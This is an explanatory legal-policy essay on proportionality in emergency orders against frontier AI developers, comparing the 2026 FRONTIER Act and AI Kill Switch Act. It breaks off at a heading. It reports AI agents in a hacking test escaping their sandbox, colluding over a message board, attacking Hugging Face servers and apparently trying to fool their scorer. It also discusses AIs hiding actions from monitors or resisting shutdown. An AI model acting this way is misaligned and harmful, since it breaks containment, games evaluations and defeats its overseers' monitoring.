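# Proportionality in restricting frontier AI developers: severity, imminence, effects on lawful activity and less restrictive measures

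## What must a regulator weigh before restricting an AI developer?

In public law, proportionality requires a government measure to serve a legitimate aim, go no further than needed, and not do more harm than good. Courts have applied it to police orders, economic regulation and limits on civil rights. It comes up in AI regulation when a government wants to stop a company from training, releasing or using a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models. A company that trains such a model is a frontier developer. Legislators need a more precise definition than "most capable", and the FRONTIER Act, a 2026 American bill, sets the threshold at more than 10^26 training operations, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office.

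A government can limit a developer's work in part, for example by barring certain users or a certain capability. This is a restriction. It can also stop the work for a time, which is a suspension. If it does either quickly, before the usual hearing or court review, it has issued an emergency order. Four considerations recur in the statutes and in the arguments about them:

- severity: how large the harm would be if it happened, as distinct from how likely it is;
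- imminence: how soon the harm, or the last chance to prevent it, will come;
- the effect on lawful activity: what permitted work by the developer, its customers and others the order would interrupt;
- less restrictive measures: whether something milder would achieve the aim well enough.

### Why the question became practical in 2026

American states had mostly avoided powers of this kind. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, found state laws converging on published safety frameworks and risk assessments. California's S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down, but the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York left that duty out. Then, on 12 June 2026, the federal government used export-control law to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's model Fable 5. *Congress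 Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) criticised this step for its lack of due process and its reliance on powers never designed for frontier AI.

The July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, followed a month later. OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises in which an AI agent (a model that works through a task using software tools) must break into a program and retrieve a secret string. The agents were supposed to have no internet access and no contact with one another, but they used the server that supplied their software packages both to reach the internet and as a message board. On 11 July they began running code on Hugging Face's servers. They ran code on dozens of them and obtained some private data, along with credentials for the company's messaging platform. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*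 (2026) attributes the attack mainly to a research model that OpenAI kept for internal use. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk and Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and the company connected it to Hugging Face the next day and disclosed the attack on 21 July.

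Neither account is fully independent of OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues spent six days on its premises, focused on 7 to 13 July, and gave the company a right to redact. They say they disclosed any redactions that were important to their conclusions. The two reports differ somewhat on what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI emphasizes attempts to look up solutions, while the outside investigators think the agents were mostly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked in order to fool it.

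Two other facts probably matter more to a regulator than the motive. The model mainly responsible was never on the market, so a power over deployment alone (making a model available to people outside the company) would not have reached it. And nine days passed between the first code execution at Hugging Face and OpenAI's discovery that its own agents were behind it, which matters because an emergency power is of little use against a danger nobody has noticed. One of OpenAI's internal teams had seen message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident in early July did not know what it meant.

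Two days after the disclosure, members of the House introduced a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order model shutdowns, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The draft is stamped 13 July, so the bill did not originate with the attack.

### What an order can stop

An order can restrict training, deployment, internal use or the release of a model's weights. Weights are the numerical parameters that determine how a model turns an input into an output, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. The four activities differ in reversibility, and it helps to ask separately whether the government can undo a mistaken order and whether anyone can undo the activity if the government fails to act.

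Training is fairly easy to stop and restart, because the developer can save the weights and continue from them later, but the lost time can't be recovered. After the July attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (a stage of training in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks) on the latest models it meant to deploy. It reported significant cost and delays to its research. On 26 August its largest planned run was still on hold, while some other work was slowly resuming under new controls. OpenAI paused voluntarily, and a company that chooses when to stop presumably suffers less than one suddenly ordered to stop.

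Deployment through a developer's own servers is the easiest activity to suspend and resume, but the loss falls largely on people other than the developer. A software firm that has built its product on the model may miss a deadline or lose a client during a two-week suspension, and lifting the suspension would not undo the harm.

Internal use means the developer's use of its own model inside the company, whether or not the model has been released. Customers would not notice if it were suspended, but an order that stopped all internal use would also stop the developer from testing its safeguards, and those tests might produce the evidence that justifies lifting the order. To come out of its own pause, OpenAI used smaller training runs and evaluations to check its models' behaviour before going further. Compliance is also harder for outsiders to verify when the restricted activity takes place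 inside the company.

Releasing the weights is a form of deployment, but unlike with hosted access, the developer cannot withdraw the model once others have downloaded it. An order to the developer would then do little. Under the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the U.S. House of Representatives bill mentioned above, an emergency order would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acts in concert with them. It seems not to cover a person who has already downloaded the weights and works alone. If a government wrongly delays a release by a month, the developer can still release the model afterward, but if the government wrongly allows the release, it has almost nothing left to order. Because the last chance to prevent a harm can come long before the harm itself, the definition of imminence has to include the timing of both.

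### The factors and the decisions they inform

A health inspector who finds contaminated oysters in a restaurant could close the restaurant or take the oysters off the menu. Severity is how ill the diners would become. Imminence is how soon the kitchen will serve the oysters, which could be tonight or, if they are in the freezer, next month. Closing the restaurant would also disrupt lawful activity, since the cooks would lose wages and a wedding party that ordered chicken would lose its booking. Removing the oysters is the less restrictive measure, and it is the right one if the contamination is confined to them. If it has spread to the refrigerator where the kitchen keeps its other food, removing the oysters would not be enough to protect the diners.

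The comparison is useful up to a point, but a model's abilities are harder to separate than dishes are. The skill of finding a flaw in someone else's server overlaps with the skill of repairing a flaw in one's own, so a restriction "by capability" has to draw a line somewhere within that overlap.

A regulator considering restrictions on a frontier AI developer makes three decisions: whether to act at all, which measure to choose, and how long to keep it in force. The proportionality factors play different roles in each decision, and people often cause confusion by arguing as though there were only one.

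Whether a regulator should act depends mainly on how severe and how imminent the harm is. A grave harm that is years away may call for new rules made through the ordinary process, with a hearing, rather than an emergency order. A trivial harm may call for no action even if it is imminent. The existence of a milder measure does not settle whether to act, because imposing that measure is also a way of acting.

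Effects on lawful activity and less restrictive measures matter most when a regulator decides *which measure to choose*. The danger may be severe enough to justify some order, but not the one the government picked. In the Hugging Face case, one option was to require a developer to run its internal tests under the same safeguards as its public products. OpenAI later measured how often its model tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold under the instructions and software that surround the model in ChatGPT. It also claims that its current system for monitoring the models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Both findings favour a milder measure than a ban on testing. However, OpenAI was assessing itself in retrospect, after an inquiry in which it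 tuned its monitors to detect this behaviour, so a regulator would want someone else to repeat the findings.

To decide how long to keep a restriction, the regulator must weigh all the factors again in light of new facts. The developer may have fixed the fault. Other companies may have released equally capable models, in which case the order still burdens one firm but protects fewer people. The burden on customers also tends to grow with time, though parts of it ease as they find substitutes. A restriction that was proportionate when imposed can therefore become disproportionate even if nobody made a mistake.

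The FRONTIER Act keeps these decisions fairly separate. The Secretary of Commerce could issue a provisional order suspending or restricting a model for up to 45 days, based on a preliminary determination that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary could issue a final order only after a provisional one, and only with a full written finding of that risk. The final order would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it on a new finding. The Secretary could limit either order to particular users, purposes or channels of access. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), also a U.S. House of Representatives bill, would tie the choice of measure to the "nature and immediacy" of an incident.

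### The structured test

Courts in many countries have turned the general idea into a sequence of questions. A measure has to pass all of them.

1. **Legitimate aim.** Is the government pursuing a purpose that the law allows? Preventing cyberattacks is one. Helping a developer's competitor is not.
2. **Suitability.** Can the measure contribute to that aim at all?
3. **Necessity.** Is there a measure that would work equally well and restrict less?
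4. **Fair balance.** Even if nothing milder would work, does the benefit to the public justify the burden on those who bear it?

*Proportionality*, Arai-Takahashi's 1999 article on the German version of the test, lists only suitability, necessity and balance, with no separate step for the aim. German courts rarely find a measure unsuitable. His few examples include a ban on agencies that arranged shared car journeys and a rule that made retailers prove their expertise in the goods they sold. A ban on ChatGPT in response to the Hugging Face attack might also have been found unsuitable, because the main cause of the attack was not a product.

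Most disputes are about necessity, where much depends on the words "equally well". On a strict reading, a milder measure that removes 99 per cent of a danger does not work as well as one that removes all of it, so the government may choose the harsher one unless that fails at the balancing step. German courts also judge necessity as of the date of the decision, so an official who had suspended too much of OpenAI's work in July would not have acted unlawfully merely because a report in August showed that monitoring would have sufficed.

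How strictly judges review a restriction depends on the right at stake. Arai-Takahashi describes close scrutiny where an authority interferes with civil and political rights, and considerable deference where the interests are economic. In economic cases the Federal Constitutional Court has required that the effectiveness of a milder alternative be clear "unambiguously in every respect", which nearly puts the burden of proof on the company bringing the complaint. A frontier developer's interest in selling access to a model looks mostly economic. The test can still defeat a restriction. In a case about prisoners awaiting trial, the court held that the authorities had to lift a ban on receiving parcels if the prisoners posed no genuine danger. Critics of strict review object that it leaves officials too little discretion and lets judges legislate. Hartmut Maurer, a German administrative lawyer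 whom Arai-Takahashi cites, replied that the constitution guarantees access to the courts because of what the state did under the Nazis, and that the legislature should change the rule if society no longer wants it.

The proportionality test grew out of Prussian police law. Histories usually start with the Kreuzberg judgment of 14 June 1882, after which the Prussian Supreme Administrative Court examined whether police measures went beyond what their objective required. As the German legal scholar Durner explains, the judgment itself narrowed a general police power that officials had stretched to cover public welfare at large. It therefore concerned permissible aims at least as much as excessive means. After the Second World War, German courts extended proportionality from administrative law to all public law, and the European Court of Justice adopted a similar set of requirements, which now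 form the background to the EU AI Act. In *Proportionality Balancing and Global Constitutionalism*, Stone Sweet and Mathews trace the method's spread from Germany across Europe, into the law of the European Convention on Human Rights, and to Canada, New Zealand, South Africa and Israel.

### The position in American law

The United States has no general rule of this kind. *All Things in Proportion?* (Mathews and Stone Sweet, 2011) describes a Supreme Court deeply divided over whether, when and how judges should balance rights, while leading constitutional courts elsewhere had settled on proportionality. Jackson's *Constitutional Law in an Age of Proportionality* devotes a part to proportionality principles that American constitutional law already recognises. But a developer cannot challenge an order in an American court simply by arguing that it was disproportionate. It has to identify a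 source of law that makes the factor it relies on relevant.

That source may be a statute. Congress can require an agency to consider disruption to customers or to prefer the least burdensome measure, but without such an instruction the agency may have no duty to do either. The Constitution is another possible source. Under "strict scrutiny", which Stone Sweet and Mathews liken to proportionality, the government must show that its measure is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Courts reserve this test for measures that restrict certain rights or use certain classifications, including many content-based limits on speech, and do not apply it to ordinary business regulation. A developer would first have to persuade the court that the order restricted a protected right.

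The remaining route is review for arbitrariness, the usual standard for federal agency actions and the one the FRONTIER Act would apply to final orders. A judge asks whether the agency considered the relevant factors and gave a reasoned explanation that fits the evidence. An agency might lose for ignoring an obvious milder option, but it would probably win if it considered that option and plausibly explained why it preferred a full suspension, even if the judge would have chosen differently.

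## What do the American bills of 2026 tell the government to weigh?

On 23 July 2026, members of the House of Representatives introduced two bills that would let a federal official order a company to stop running an AI model. The FRONTIER Act, sponsored by Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts), would give this power to the Secretary of Commerce. The AI Kill Switch Act, sponsored by Ted Lieu (D-California) and Nathaniel Moran (R-Texas), would give it to the Secretary of Homeland Security. Neither bill has a clause listing severity, imminence, lawful activity and less restrictive measures as things to weigh before issuing an order, though some of these factors do appear in the bills. A factor can prevent an order if it is among the conditions that trigger one, but it might never affect an order if officials consider it only when drafting general rules.

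### The FRONTIER Act

Under section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce must find that a developer's work on a model "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", where imminent means present or impending. Severity and imminence are therefore conditions of every order. The harm must reach a fixed scale of death, injury or property damage, and it must come about in one of three ways:

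- the model gives help that is not publicly available in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
- with no meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

Harm that arises in some other way does not count, however large. For example, if a gang closely supervised a model throughout a cyberattack, the second item would not apply. The first item might still apply if the model gave the gang help it couldn't get elsewhere.

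The definition also excludes information that people can already find in much the same form. This resembles the suitability step of the proportionality test, because suppressing a model achieves little if a library holds the same instructions. But the information must be available from a source "other than a foundation model". A foundation model is a broadly trained, general-purpose model, so a developer could not use this exclusion by pointing to a rival's chatbot that gives the same answers, though it might still argue that the rival had made the help publicly available.

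A Secretary who has found the risk can limit an order to certain users, purposes or channels, or make it depend on facts, including whether particular safeguards are in place. For example, a model could stay on the market under an order that forbade customers to use it for finding software flaws, forbade that use only to customers the developer had not vetted, or allowed it only while a specified monitoring system was running. These options are all discretionary, since the bill uses "may" for each of them. Nothing in section 8 would forbid the Secretary to suspend the whole model without considering a narrower order, although a court reviewing the final order for arbitrariness might still object.

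The Secretary's written finding must set out the facts and the main reasons for concluding that the risk exists. The order must identify the model, describe the dangerous conduct, state the restriction and give the criteria for lifting it. Neither document has to include the Secretary's reasons for rejecting a narrower restriction or an estimate of how many customers will lose the service. The phrase "lawful activity" appears in the definition of catastrophic risk, but there it protects the lawful activity of the federal government.

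If the developer could remove the danger by correcting something, the order must describe the correction. Under the next paragraph of the bill, the Secretary can issue an order even if no correction is available or the Secretary has not identified one. This makes sense for a repair that would take six weeks, since it would protect nobody in the meantime. It also spares the Secretary from having to argue during an attack about whether a proposed patch works. But the wording also covers a repair that would take an hour. In that case, the developer has to rely on the notice provision, which gives it a chance to fix the problem before the first order unless the Secretary determines that the danger is too close. If the developer fixes the problem in time, there is no longer a ground for the order.

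Unless the Secretary provides otherwise, an order also covers later versions made by modifying the model, such as through further training or merging with another model. It also covers new models trained in substantial part on the restricted model's outputs. Without this rule, a developer could evade an order by lightly retraining the model and renaming it. But the rule keeps a repaired version under the same restriction as the faulty one until the Secretary releases it. The order seems not to cover earlier versions, because they were not made by modifying the restricted model, so a developer could perhaps move its customers back to one.

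An over-broad order is easier to challenge once it has been issued. The Secretary must rescind it, in whole or in part, when the developer has met the criteria stated in the order, or when the activity would not present an imminent catastrophic risk without the order or that part of it. Suppose the Secretary suspends a model because it can break into computer networks. One hospital uses the model to summarise patient notes, and another uses it to find weak points in its own network. The developer could argue that summarising notes poses no imminent catastrophic risk, so the Secretary must lift that part of the order. The second hospital's use is harder to defend because it relies on the model's ability to break into networks. It would not help to show that the hospital will be easier to attack without the tool, since section 8 gives no weight to the value of a use. The section gives the right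 to apply for rescission only to the developer, not to the hospitals.

The developer might do better by proposing safeguards. An order can depend on whether safeguards are present, so the developer could argue that the Secretary must lift the order for every customer who has them. If so, the duty to rescind works much like a less-restrictive-measures test applied after the order is made. I am not confident that a court would accept this argument, because removing part of an order is not obviously the same as replacing an unconditional ban with a conditional one.

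The bill does contain a rule for weighing a model's benefits, but only auditors apply it. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed independent verification organisation to judge whether their precautions are adequate to ensure that the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An auditor that finds a failure bad enough to pose an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the matter to the Secretary, who decides only whether the risk exists and does not weigh benefits. An order could therefore lawfully stop a model whose benefits exceed its risks. One argument for this arrangement is that estimates of a model's benefits are speculative, and an official with days to act would probably have to take them from the developer.

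### The AI Kill Switch Act

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security can issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. This means that an AI system has sabotaged a lawful instruction to shut it down; caused deaths or economic damage above a set level through conduct that its developer or operator did not intend; concealed a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism; or pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend (a "loss-of-control scenario").

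Only the type of incident defined by deaths or economic damage requires any harm. An AI agent that hid the deletion of a single file from its monitoring software might qualify, even if the owner restored the file a minute later. Because such a minor event could trigger a response, the bill's requirement that the response be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident" matters a great deal.

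That phrase compares the response only with the incident, not with the burden on customers or with milder responses. The "nature" of an incident presumably includes its severity, though the bill uses that word elsewhere and not here. "Immediacy" is an odd word for an event that has already happened, and probably refers to whether the incident is still going on or could soon recur. American courts have no general doctrine that would add a necessity test, and in ordinary English a response can be proportionate simply because it is as serious as what provoked it. On that reading, the Secretary could shut down a system after a grave incident even if disabling one of its capabilities would have ended the danger.

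The bill does set out milder measures, in the part about rules for companies. The Secretary must consider requiring companies to have the technical means to do the following:

- throttle the system, by slowing the rate at which it runs, limiting user access or reducing the computing power allotted to it;
- disable or restrict one of its capabilities;
- suspend it;
- shut it down;
- move operations that depend on it to a backup system or an earlier version.

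The measures are not listed strictly from mild to severe, since moving to an earlier version comes last even though it mainly makes a shutdown easier to bear. If the newest model were shut down, a delivery company that uses it to plan routes might keep working with the previous one, with somewhat worse routes.

These measures are supposed to match the "severity and immediacy" of a risk, which is close to what a proportionality test would require. But the Secretary only has to *consider* requiring companies to be capable of them, and could decide against it. The rules must require a shorter list of abilities: stopping the system from running, ending user access, suspending particular accounts, users or patterns of use, and shutting the system down. The emergency clause refers back to this shorter list, in which only suspension is selective. Since an order "may include" the listed actions,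 the Secretary could probably order throttling as well, but a company that never had to build a throttle may not have one when an incident happens.

The risk of disrupting critical infrastructure has the same weak status. The Secretary must consider it when writing the rules, but the emergency clause does not mention it. The rules could require companies to keep a backup ready for a power grid that relies on their model, which would help. But no express instruction about orders would require an official to ask which utilities use the model before ordering a shutdown.

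The bill sets a binding list of factors for fines, so a company facing a fine would have more factors to argue from than a company facing a shutdown. When setting a penalty, the Secretary must consider the gravity and duration of the violation, the company's culpability, its earlier violations, its good-faith efforts, whether it disclosed the violation voluntarily, and anything else that justice requires.

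Two duties on the company soften an order. It must preserve the model's weights and operating records, so a shutdown need not destroy the model. It must also notify operators and users, as far as practicable, of the order and how it might affect them. This notice comes after the order, so it helps them adapt but gives them no say in the choice of measure. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, the bill contains no duty to lift an order once the danger has gone.

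The two bills also reach different companies and activities. The Kill Switch Act applies to systems whose training would cost more than $100 million in computing at American cloud prices. It covers only companies that earned at least $500 million from such technology in the previous year, so a well-funded laboratory with no product to sell would fall outside it. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power has no revenue requirement. It also covers training, whereas the actions listed in the Kill Switch Act all concern running a model or giving people access to it.

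### Lieu's account of his bill

In *AI is already too powerful*, published in August, Lieu (2026) described the Kill Switch Act's response as "graduated by design: restrict first, shut down only when nothing less will do". That would be a strict less-restrictive-measures test, but the bill he introduced three weeks earlier contains no such test.

The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) is somewhat closer to the text. It says the bill would establish a graduated framework that matches the government's tools to the severity of an incident, but the bill would only have the Secretary consider one. A future Secretary might well follow Lieu's approach, and a court might read "proportionate" as he does. But if Congress wants a shutdown to be the last resort, it could add a sentence requiring the Secretary to find that no less restrictive action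 would contain the incident.

The description and the text also differ on timing. Lieu writes of a power over a model "that poses a catastrophic risk", and his office presents the bill as a response to both of that summer's emergencies, the export-control order on Anthropic's models and the attack on Hugging Face. Neither seems likely to have met the bill's trigger. By Lieu's own account, the government issued the June order because it judged the models' guardrails insufficient, which is a concern about what might happen rather than an incident that had happened.

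It is less clear that the Hugging Face attack would count as a covered incident. Such an incident must occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming is deliberate testing for weaknesses), and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released. The government could reply that the agents had left the test by the time they were running code on another company's servers. It could also argue that an unreleased model is covered, because the bill defines the technology by computing cost alone and OpenAI sells other models that qualify. Both replies seem reasonable given the bill's purpose, but it would be awkward for the Secretary to have to litigate them over the very case the sponsors cite.

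Lieu's criticism of the June order is still persuasive. He objected that Washington had "no defined risk thresholds, no graduated options" and had to improvise with a trade law. His bill would at least define an incident for officials and make companies build some of the controls in advance, which matters because a government can hardly choose a milder measure that nobody has the technical means to carry out.

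### The two bills compared

| Factor | FRONTIER Act, section 8 | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | A condition of any order: the risk must be catastrophic | Part of an incident's "nature" at most; three of the four kinds of incident require no harm |
| Imminence | A condition of any order, but no incident need have happened | An incident must already have happened; the response must fit its "immediacy" |
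| Effects on lawful activity | No duty to weigh them | The Secretary considers disruption to critical infrastructure when making rules, not when issuing orders |
| Less restrictive measures | The Secretary may issue a narrow order but need not | The response must be "proportionate"; the fuller list of milder measures is a consideration for rules |
| A fix by the developer | The order must describe it, but its availability does not prevent an order | No provision |
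| Lifting the order | Required to the extent that the risk has gone | No express duty |

The FRONTIER Act makes orders hard to justify but leaves their content largely to the Secretary. The Kill Switch Act allows orders in many more situations but requires the response to fit the incident. Suppose a bank's AI agent moves small sums without permission and hides the transfers from its monitor. The FRONTIER Act would probably not allow an order, because the harm is far from catastrophic. The Secretary could issue one under the Kill Switch Act, and a "proportionate" response ought to mean suspending the bank's account rather than shutting the model down for everyone.

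If laboratory tests showed that an unreleased model gave real help in making a pathogen, and the developer was about to release it, the Commerce Secretary could suspend the release or restrict only the biological capability. The Homeland Security Secretary could not act until an incident occurred. The Kill Switch Act's limit on timing is a poor substitute for a test of severity and necessity when the harm is irreversible.

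If Congress passed both bills, their powers would overlap. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would be the only way any federal official, including the President, could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk, unless another law expressly referred to it. The Kill Switch Act has no such reference. The Homeland Security Secretary could presumably still use that Act to issue an order about an incident that was over or too small to be catastrophic, but an order to stop a catastrophic attack in progress might be unenforceable. The Secretary's legal position would therefore be weakest in the most serious incidents. Congress could solve this problem by inserting a cross-reference in the Kill Switch Act.

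### Arguments over the bills

Supporters of the Kill Switch Act mostly argue for the shutdown capability itself. In statements released by Rep. Ted Lieu's office, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said that no law currently guarantees that companies can shut down their most powerful systems. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network argued that developers able to monitor and stop their agents would release products faster and win customers in riskier markets. Connor Leahy of ControlAI called the bill a great step but said that the risk of human extinction needed more work. Lieu's office also cites a poll in which 86 per cent of voters supported requiring companies to maintain a shutdown capability. The poll is much better evidence of support for the capability than of when voters would want the government to use it.

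The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act stress how few companies it would affect. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes Obernolte as saying that the bill would protect Americans from catastrophic risk and give developers "clear rules of the road". His cosponsor Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, said that not every developer should face the same regulation. This is a kind of proportionality, but it concerns which companies have duties and does not assure those companies that an emergency order would be narrow.

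The main objections to the bill concern other parts of it. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that supports the Kill Switch Act, objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill would override state safeguards and give whistleblowers no way to report violations. Overriding state law, which lawyers call preemption, was also the main subject of a debate on 1 December, which Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, wanted states to keep their authority over matters such as fraud and children's safety, but accepted that catastrophic risks crossing state lines were a federal matter. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, wanted one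 national standard. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center thought Congress should match the strongest state protections.

The omission of an express duty to weigh lawful activity deserves more attention than it has had. The best reason for leaving it out is speed. An official dealing with an attack in progress has no time to survey a model's customers, and each mandatory factor gives the developer another ground to challenge the order. But this mainly justifies exempting the first, provisional order. By the time of a final order under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary will have had days or weeks to learn who depends on the model, so a duty to consider those people then would not delay anything urgent.

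### Later proposals and the position in December 2026

Congress could write a clause covering all four factors mostly in words already in these bills. Severity and immediacy appear together in the Kill Switch Act's provision on graduated measures, and disruption of critical infrastructure comes immediately after that provision. The FRONTIER Act has wording for narrow orders. Drafters would have to extend the concern about disruption to other lawful users, add a duty to prefer the milder of two adequate measures, and apply the clause to the decision to issue an order.

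Trahan may be able to do this, as she is revising the FRONTIER Act. She released a new section-by-section summary with her announcement of 19 November, carried by Targeted News Service, and promised that the full text would follow. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) said of the revision only that it would not preempt state laws more protective than the federal one. Ten days after the announcement she had still not released the text, so section 8 as introduced in July remained the best guide to the emergency power. Fiefia plans to reintroduce a bill in Utah. Keith says it would require safety protocols, incident reports and protection for employees who disclose problems, but mentions no power to stop a model.

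Neither House bill had become law by the start of December. The Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu wants to pass it in the lame-duck session, the weeks between the November election and the new Congress in January. House Democrats elected him caucus chair on 18 November, which will give him some influence over the chamber's agenda next year. The new text of the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, is still to come. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

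Their prospects after that are better but unclear. Democrats won majorities in both chambers, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. It also reports that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a select panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), sees interest from both parties in mandatory kill switches, but expects divided government to make the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

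## How severe and how near must the danger be?

The two bills in the U.S. House of Representatives set quite different minimums for harm. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act treats a risk as catastrophic if a developer's work could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. All of that harm must come from a single incident of a kind listed in the bill. The AI Kill Switch Act sets its minimums at 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage, but its other triggers require no harm.

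### Harm thresholds

The FRONTIER Act's figures apply to predicted harm, since the bill requires a "foreseeable and material risk" of harm on that scale. It sets no probability for "material", so two Secretaries could interpret it very differently.

The bills also count different losses. The FRONTIER Act counts damage to property, including intangible property but not a fall in share prices. The Kill Switch Act counts "economic damages", which probably include lost sales and wages. Suppose a model that runs a container port stops every crane for a week and costs shippers $300 million without breaking anything. The loss would pass the Kill Switch Act's threshold but not the FRONTIER Act's, because it is too small and no property was damaged.

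The words "single incident" exclude harm that is large only when many incidents are added together. If a model with nobody supervising it defrauded 200,000 pensioners of $6,000 each, the loss would total $1.2 billion, but the Commerce Secretary could act only by persuading a court that the whole campaign was one incident.

A more basic objection to the list of kinds of danger is that Congress would be using a definition written for another purpose. The FRONTIER Act takes it almost word for word from S.B. 53, the transparency law that California passed in 2025. In a transparency law, the definition determines what a developer has to assess and write about. If it omits a danger, the developer's published safety framework may omit it too, and the legislature can correct the definition the next year. But if the definition limits an emergency power, the Secretary cannot act against an omitted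 danger even if it is already killing people.

Suppose a hospital group lets a model set drug doses without review, and a fault in the model kills 60 patients in one night. The death toll passes the threshold, but the incident probably fits none of the listed kinds, because murder and assault require a guilty state of mind, a wrong dose is not a cyberattack, and the model has not evaded anyone's control.

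One reason to keep the list is that it stops the Secretary from using an emergency power on ordinary product failures, which other agencies can handle. Another is that large developers would have to assess whether each model "could pose a catastrophic risk", and using one definition throughout the bill would let the Secretary draw on those assessments when deciding whether to issue an order. But Congress could deal with the hospital case by dropping the list for emergency orders alone and keeping the full definition for the transparency duties.

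The bill's reporting duties cover far more incidents than its power to stop a model. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary from the Canary Institute, notes that three of the four kinds of incident that developers must report require no harm: unauthorised access to the weights, loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer to get round controls. The commentary welcomes a high threshold for the stronger powers, and it reads loss of control as covering any model that breaks out of its test environment. On that reading, OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face attack within 72 hours. An order to stop the model would have been harder to justify, because the attack killed nobody and the theft of some private data falls far short of $1 billion in damage. The Secretary would have had to rely on what the agents might have done next.

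### Trading severity against probability

Setting a minimum level of harm doesn't settle how likely that harm must be. German police law uses the *je-desto* rule (roughly, "the more, the less"): the greater the possible harm, the lower the probability the police need before they may act. Officers who smell gas in a block of flats can evacuate it on a weaker suspicion than they would need to close the street over a loose kerbstone.

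In its simplest form, the rule multiplies the two quantities:

- a 10% chance of 60 deaths: 0.10 × 60 = 6 expected deaths
- a 0.1% chance of 6,000 deaths: 0.001 × 6,000 = 6 expected deaths

An official who would suspend a model to prevent the 60 deaths should therefore be just as willing to suspend one to prevent the 6,000, even though the larger disaster is a hundred times less likely.

American courts have treated danger as a combination of probability and severity, so that a small chance of a large harm could qualify. The federal appeals court in Washington did this in 1976 when it upheld limits on lead in petrol. In *Dow Chemical Co. v. Blum* (1979), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan applied the same idea to emergency orders against pesticides. A judge might read the word "material" in the FRONTIER Act the same way, and accept a lower probability for a pandemic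 than for a billion-dollar theft, but the bill contains no instruction to do so.

The expected toll is only as reliable as the probability used to calculate it. Insurers can estimate the chance of a warehouse fire from the many that have occurred, but there is no comparable record of attacks with frontier models. If one competent evaluator puts the chance of the 6,000 deaths at 1 in 1,000 and another puts it at 1 in 100,000, the expected toll is 6 or 0.06, and the Secretary can justify either decision by choosing which evaluator to rely on.

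Very large harms cause a different problem. Some researchers think that advanced AI could kill everyone. A one-in-a-million chance of losing 8 billion people is 8,000 expected deaths, far more than in the examples above, so the rule would justify suspending any model if nobody could rule out that chance. It would also justify suspending the model forever, since no test could bring the probability down to zero. But if a model had a one-in-a-million chance of helping to prevent such a disaster, the same arithmetic would count against suspending it.

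After the attacks of 11 September 2001, police in North Rhine-Westphalia searched data on large numbers of students for possible terrorists. In a 2006 ruling on the search, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held that even when the most important interests are at stake, the police need a sufficient probability of harm based on concrete facts, and that a general sense of threat is not enough. Greater severity can therefore lower the required probability only up to a point. For a frontier model, a concrete fact could be a test in which the model completed a dangerous task, or a log of someone attempting one with its help. A general argument that sufficiently capable AI is dangerous would not count, even if it is correct, because it applies equally to every developer and gives no reason for an emergency order against one in particular.

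It also helps to multiply only the harm the order would prevent, not all the harm the model might cause.

### The precautionary reply

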